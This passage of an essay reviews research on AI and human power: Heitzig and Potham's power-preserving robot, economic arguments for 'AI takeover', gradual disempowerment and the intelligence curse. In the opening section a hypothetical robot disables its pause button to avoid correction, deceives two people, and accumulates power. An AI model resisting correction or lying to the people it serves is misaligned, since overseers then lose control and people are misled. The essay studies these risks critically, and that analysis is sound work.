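Its response to being turned off is more worrying. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It would usually disable the destroy button, because pressing that button would permanently end its help to people, but it would usually leave the pause button working. In their simulation, a person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disables the pause button if it predicts that she will press it more than about one in every 11 times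 she has the chance. If her power without the robot were only 50, the same equations imply a limit of about one in 100. As in the off-switch game, a more capable machine could therefore have less reason to accept correction, here because people lose more while it is paused.

The robot might also deceive people. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If they have correct beliefs about each other, one is certain to achieve their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will not cooperate, both decide to cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. Their power is then greater and more equal, so the robot has reason to lie.

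An AI designed to protect human power could also gain power for itself. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot opening boxes of switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands over the readable ones and moves on to the next box, because in this example it can't explain the others, and handing them over would only waste time. People gain power with every box, but the robot gains more. Research could have the same result if the robot alone understood most of the discoveries.

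The robot would do these things only if it expected them to increase total human power, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such actions should count as undesirable. That is little reassurance if the robot's model of the world is wrong, since people might then need the pause button most. Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger and would have the robot favour actions that score well without always choosing the highest-scoring one. They also want independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

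### Do more options mean more agency?

A measure based on possible goals captures part of what Amartya Sen means by agency, acting on behalf of what one values. Unlike a measure based on satisfying people's wishes, it still counts a woman's lack of access to education as a loss if she has stopped wanting an education because she has never been allowed one. A robot guided by this measure would also gain nothing by persuading her to want less.

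But the measure works badly for shared decisions. It gives someone who cannot influence an outcome 0 bits if the outcome is certain, but −1 bit if it is a coin toss. For one voter among millions, a close election is almost such a coin toss. Looking only at who wins, a machine that cancelled the election and appointed the winner would therefore raise every voter's measured power by about 1 bit, even though the voters together would have lost the power to choose their government.

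Heitzig and Potham suggest also measuring what groups can achieve together, which might correct this, but they do not develop the idea. They point out that the list of goals can distort the result because some goals come in many more variations than others. For example, a choice among eight kinds of breakfast cereal could count for more than a choice between two careers.

People also sometimes exercise their agency by giving up options. A woman who joins a closed religious order may have fewer choices for the rest of her life, but she has done what she believes is right. A robot that valued future options would have reason to stop her. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot decides whether to give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. With their settings, it gives her the pill only if the chance that she will take it at any given time is below about one in a million. Most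 people would probably approve of withholding that pill, but the robot's decision does not depend on whether she has good reasons for taking it.

The measure also does not require that people be able to overrule the robot. A robot that increased everyone's options could therefore still dominate them in Pettit's sense, because they would keep a working pause button only as long as the robot judged it worth having.

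Heitzig and Potham mention another possible use of the measure, in which an AI would help its users with their actual goals but reject any plan that would reduce total human power in the long run. It would then have less reason to reorganise people's lives to give them more options, and it could help a woman join a religious order if the effect on everyone else was small enough. But the AI would still decide which plans broke the rule, so people would need a separate way to correct it that did not depend on its estimate of their power.

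## Would economic competition leave people in control?

Even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it to do, people could still lose power without any AI trying to take it. Owners might hand their decisions to AI because competitors who did so earned more. People who owned no AI might lose influence because companies and governments no longer needed their work.

### Why would owners give up decisions?

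Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use "AI takeover" for any outcome in which AI makes the key decisions and people can't interfere, even if people handed over those decisions voluntarily. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) They argue that competition is a reason to expect a takeover, because each firm can cut costs and win customers by letting AI make more decisions. A firm that would rather keep its managers in charge may have to do the same or lose its business to rivals. Slow human decisions also come to limit the whole economy, and Growiec and Prettner doubt that people would pass up the large gains from removing that limit for long.

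An invented example shows how strong the pressure could be. A company takes 100 days to develop a product. It then gives 95 days of the work to an AI that is 100 times faster, and its managers keep the five days they spend on approvals. The AI finishes its part in just under a day, so the whole process takes 5.95 days, about 17 times faster than before. A rival that also gives the approvals to AI finishes in one day, which is 100 times faster. The first company can only catch up by cutting the time its managers spend, because even an infinitely fast AI would leave the five days of approvals.

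The software company that He and colleagues studied did something similar when it let AI review more of its code. But managers slow a company down only if the AI has to wait for them. They could instead set budgets and limits in advance, or check a sample of decisions afterwards. Competitors also can't gain from skipping a step that the law requires of everyone. Drug companies, for example, wait years for trials and approval because they can't legally sell a drug without them. Such rules are harder to maintain between countries that distrust each other, and Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to let AI decide may be strongest in the military.

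They also expect decision-making to become more concentrated. A company can't copy its best manager, but it could run copies of its best AI on all the computers it can get. A small lead could therefore grow until one system dominated the rest. If that system obeyed its owner, the owner would gain much of the power now spread among many managers. This is more speculative than the argument about speed, since several companies with similar systems might limit one another's power.

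### Is faster growth worth the risk?

Growiec and Prettner ask whether a benevolent planner, choosing for all of humanity, would accept an AI takeover. They assume that the economy grows by 1.75% a year if human decisions remain the bottleneck, and perhaps by 20% to 30% if they don't. But a takeover might also lead to human extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how much people benefit from becoming richer, which the model represents with a standard formula:

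**Utility = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)**

Here C is consumption, and a higher θ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and utility can rise without limit. If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1 ÷ (θ − 1). With θ at 1.5, the value that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 2. Their results imply that today's consumption already gives a utility of about 1.99, so even unlimited wealth would add only about 0.01, far less than the 1.99 that would be lost through extinction.

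The planner's answer therefore changes enormously with θ. These figures assume 30% growth after a takeover and a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year:

| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop the development of AI. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. An economy growing by 30% a year would make up for that loss in about eight years, so the figure is a poor guide to what governments should spend before any such growth begins. But spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of world output, so the conclusion that people spend too little would hold even if the estimate were much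 lower.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones examined cases that favour taking the gamble. In one, utility is unbounded, as in the first two rows of the table. In another, AI cures diseases and people live longer. Growiec and Prettner accept that this would make the gamble more attractive whatever the value of θ. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. For instance, if AI had an even chance of doubling everyone's remaining years or killing everyone at once, people now alive would have the same expected number of years left. A planner who also cared about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

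Real decision-makers face a different choice from the planner's. The head of an AI company gets much of the profit from moving faster, while everyone shares the risk. Growiec and Prettner note that a few company and political leaders will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

The model also assigns no value to people's control over their future, except where losing it threatens their survival. Its best outcome is a takeover in which a well-meaning AI makes all the key decisions in a very rich world. People who value making those decisions themselves would gain less from a takeover, so they would presumably accept less risk than in the model.

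### When machines replace workers

Even if owners stay in charge of their AI, other people's power will depend partly on whether AI complements their work or substitutes for it. AI complements people's work when it makes them more valuable, as a bulldozer does for its driver. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that people whose work complements AI remain indispensable and can therefore insist on a share of what they help produce. If AI replaces them, they lose economic and political bargaining power, and may become trapped with no way to improve their position.

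In the past, technology mostly complemented human labor. Median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, and about 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Brynjolfsson also expects technology that complements workers to create more wealth in the long run than technology that replaces them. He imagines the mythical inventor Daedalus automating every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and all the clay pots they wanted, but none of the medicines or other products invented since.

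Brynjolfsson nevertheless thinks businesses and researchers have too much incentive to build substitutes for workers. A manager can cut costs by automating a job that already exists, which is easier than inventing a product and finding customers for it. A researcher who copies a human skill at least knows the task is possible. Neither bears the harm to a town whose main employer no longer needs workers there.

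Workers can also lose influence without losing their jobs. Brynjolfsson draws on a theory of contracts in which whoever controls something indispensable gets a say in decisions as well as a higher income. A worker's knowledge used to be hard to take away because it was in the worker's head, but a company can own knowledge stored in software. The customer-support assistant in Brynjolfsson's later study passed the best agents' methods on to novices, which may have made the best agents easier to replace.

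### Higher wages, less power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live performance may be supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some supplementary work entirely to them.

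People would still earn wages, because using a computer for their work would mean not using it for something else. But nobody would earn more than it would cost to replace them with computers. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, and it takes 10 units of computing power to do each one's job. If a unit of computing power produces $5,000 a year, each worker earns $50,000. The workers' share of total income is then:

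**Labour share = workers' computing equivalent ÷ (computers + workers' computing equivalent)**

The workers are equivalent to 10,000 units of computing power. If the economy also has 10,000 units of computing power, the labour share is 50%. If computing power grows to 990,000 units, total income rises fiftyfold and the labour share falls to 1%, but each worker still earns $50,000.

But the workers have lost most of their bargaining power. If they had all gone on strike at the start, output would have halved. Now it would fall by only 1%, so the owners of the computers could easily wait for the strike to end. Restrepo points out that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, whereas people in his fully automated economy "would not be missed".

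Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. That would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. He accepts that the argument can fail if people also need land or other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for those resources. People would also need permission to set up the zone, and they might lack the power to get it.

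In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit so reliably. Restrepo compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation, which leaves open whether workers would be better off than they are today. Thompson and colleagues note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also warn that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute, whereas Restrepo assumes that competition prevents this.

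Some economists think people will remain indispensable. Under a common assumption about how physical and mental work combine, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour can keep a fixed share of income if one essential physical task can't be automated. If physical work has a weight of 30% in producing output, for example, workers would receive 30% of income however much computing power there was. They would keep that share only until robots could do the task.

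Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply to Restrepo that people will be needed to decide what AI should do, check its work and accept liability for it. They argue that without enough checking, an economy could produce more and more output that only looks useful. That risk is a good reason for society to keep people involved, but individual firms may still profit from skipping the checks if others suffer the consequences.

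If people's work is no longer needed, taxes could still make them rich. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests giving workers a small part of the growing output. In its example, a tax of about 1% on income from computing would double every worker's income. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. But redistribution wouldn't restore the bargaining power people had when they were needed. As Brynjolfsson points out, they would be in a weak position to stop someone from ending the payments.

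### Would governments still need their people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to society as a whole. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also simply because the institutions need them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives even dictators some reason to educate their subjects and keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

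AI could weaken both kinds at once. Payments to workers make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced workers, most households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those households wanted. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Those companies could use their wealth to influence voters and weaken regulation, and so grow richer still.

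Culture could change in a similar way. Ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers would eventually disappear. If AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves, it could survive even if it destroyed its followers. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations that users shared became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues say this pattern has done little harm.

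They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. This could happen even if welfare payments worked perfectly. In the absolute form, people can no longer afford necessities such as food, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of essays, but focus on what the powerful have to gain. Governments and companies invest in people because productive people make them stronger. If power came from owning AI instead, they would have less reason to invest in people. In Drago and Laine's example from ancient warfare, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, which helped them dominate everyone else. Iron later let rulers arm large numbers of ordinary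 people, and power became less concentrated.

Obedient machines could also remove a check on anyone trying to seize power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. A machine army built to obey its commanders would have attacked. Obedience makes AI less likely to take power for itself, but it can also let a few people take power without the cooperation of thousands of others.

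### Is AI like oil?

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments. A ruler who can live off oil revenue depends less on taxing the public and so needs its consent less. Drago and Laine see AI as a similar source of wealth that would free rulers from depending on their people.

Norway and Botswana are well-known exceptions to the resource curse. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana discovered diamonds soon after independence in 1966, and its leaders set up fairly accountable institutions early on. It grew quickly for decades and kept holding elections, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. These cases suggest that a country may be able to avoid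 the intelligence curse if it decides how to share the wealth from AI before that wealth arrives.

Researchers also disagree about how general the curse is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, after governments had taken control of much of the revenue from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on who receives the money, and the same could be true of AI.

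Norway and Botswana are less reassuring exceptions than they seem, because both still needed their people. Norwegians run the country's hospitals, pay taxes on their wages and serve in its army. No oil state has ever been able to replace nearly all its workers, soldiers and officials with machines, so the danger with AI may be greater than in even the worst of those states.

Qatar may be closer to a comfortable version of the intelligence curse. Oil and gas revenue pays for free healthcare and education, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens pay no income tax but have little say in how the country is governed. They have income without much bargaining power, although many are probably content. The government still relies on them to fill many official posts.

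### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment give technology too much control over events. In these accounts, each loss of human influence leads to another, with almost no resistance. Jedlička thinks strikes, political movements and serious conflict are more realistic. People would also react to what they expected AI to do, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing power could therefore lead people to restrict AI while they still had most of that power.

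The criticism is fair if gradual disempowerment is meant as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but they mainly explain why resistance might fail. Drago and Laine leave more room for resistance. They say culture and institutions can hold out against economic incentives, though they expect the incentives to matter more in the long run. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Workers can win a strike when their employer needs them, but much less easily once AI can do their jobs. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, when people have more bargaining power but less evidence that they are about to lose it.

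Another objection is that humans would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people might stop earning wages, but finds the economic argument unconvincing because a small fraction of people would still own capital and earn a large income from it. Owners don't have to understand everything their companies do to earn that income, since shareholders today rarely have that understanding and usually still get paid.

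If this is right, humanity as a whole would keep its power, but most people would lose theirs. In Bales's terms, humanity would not be disenfranchised, since humans would still shape the future, but this would do little for anyone without shares. The number of people who owned capital when wages disappeared would also matter, because those who owned none would have no wages to buy it with.

Even the owners might eventually lose control. Shareholders can vote to dismiss a company's managers, but they might have to rely on the company's AI to find out how well the company was being run. If competition made it expensive to question the AI's advice, owners might keep the profits while making fewer and fewer real decisions.

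### AI that helps workers

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that governments can encourage companies to build AI that complements workers. They propose taxing workers and equipment more equally, so that companies aren't rewarded for replacing people. They also propose funding research on technology that makes workers more useful. For example, an AI system might help a nurse with tasks that only a doctor could do before, instead of doing the nurse's job.

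AI that automates work can be hard to tell apart from AI that augments workers. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction "conceptually vague, empirically undertested". Brynjolfsson uses Amazon as an example of augmentation, because it reinvented bookselling instead of just replacing cashiers with robots. The paper asks in reply whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. The same technology can also help one worker and replace another, as when a tool that makes nurses more valuable means a hospital may need fewer doctors.

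The larger problem is that a complement may later become a substitute. If the AI can work without the nurse, a hospital that keeps her will have higher costs than one that doesn't. Supporting complements could still delay the loss of bargaining power and give people time to agree on other protections.

### Tools instead of agents

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes building powerful AI tools but not systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would enforce this with limits on computing power and strict legal liability for the most dangerous combinations.

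*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) sets out the main objection. A system that can act is usually more useful than one that can only advise, so customers will pay more for it. In the product-development example, the company whose managers still gave approvals used AI as a tool and lost to the rival that let AI do everything. Tools could therefore win only if rules applied to nearly all competitors, including those in other countries. Tools alone would also do little to spread power. If ten people with excellent tools could do the work of 10,000, their employer would have little need for the other 9,990.

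### Technology that protects people

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* calls for faster progress on technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. These include better ventilation and vaccines to protect against pandemics, and software mathematically proved secure. Drago and Laine support a similar approach because technology shapes incentives, as iron weapons did. If ordinary people are hard to attack or coerce, those who control powerful AI have less to gain from trying.

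But it is often unclear whether a technology is defensive. A program that finds weaknesses in software can help its owner repair them or an attacker exploit them. Defence may also develop too slowly. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested that governments should be able to reduce the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, in case gentler measures failed. This would require the kind of central power his approach otherwise tries to avoid.

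### A superintelligence for everyone

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which a central AI automates all valuable work and everyone lives on a share of its output. His proposal would leave more choices to individuals, and AI could be especially useful to people who can't afford a lawyer, a tutor or an accountant.

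But people would still depend on the company that ran their AI. Equal access to AI would not give them equal power, either. Suppose a tenant and her landlord each have a superintelligent lawyer, but the landlord can afford a thousand times as much computing power to prepare his case. The tenant may understand her rights better than any tenant does today and still lose. A personal AI also would not give her bargaining power at work if her employer could run the same AI without her.

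### Is superintelligence collective?

The economist Glen Weyl sees superintelligence in groups of people as well as in machines. Companies, markets and democracies already achieve things that no individual could, and he wants technology to help people cooperate without giving up their differences. In *Plurality* (2024), he and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describe ways to do this. When Taiwan was deciding how to regulate Uber in 2015, it used an online system called Polis, in which people voted on one another's statements. Polis highlighted statements that appealed to groups who otherwise disagreed, and these helped the government write new rules.

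This approach could help people act before they lose their bargaining power, though Drago and Laine do not expect better coordination technology to arrive soon enough to solve the problem by itself. Consultation also works only if those in power act on the results.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests a deeper objection. Companies and governments have served people partly because they were made up of people, who could refuse to work, leave or demand something in return. A company that replaced its staff with AI might become far more capable and still be collective in Weyl's sense, but the people it replaced would no longer have any influence over it. To keep power over such institutions, people would need rights that did not depend on being useful, and a way to enforce those rights against owners who no longer needed their work.
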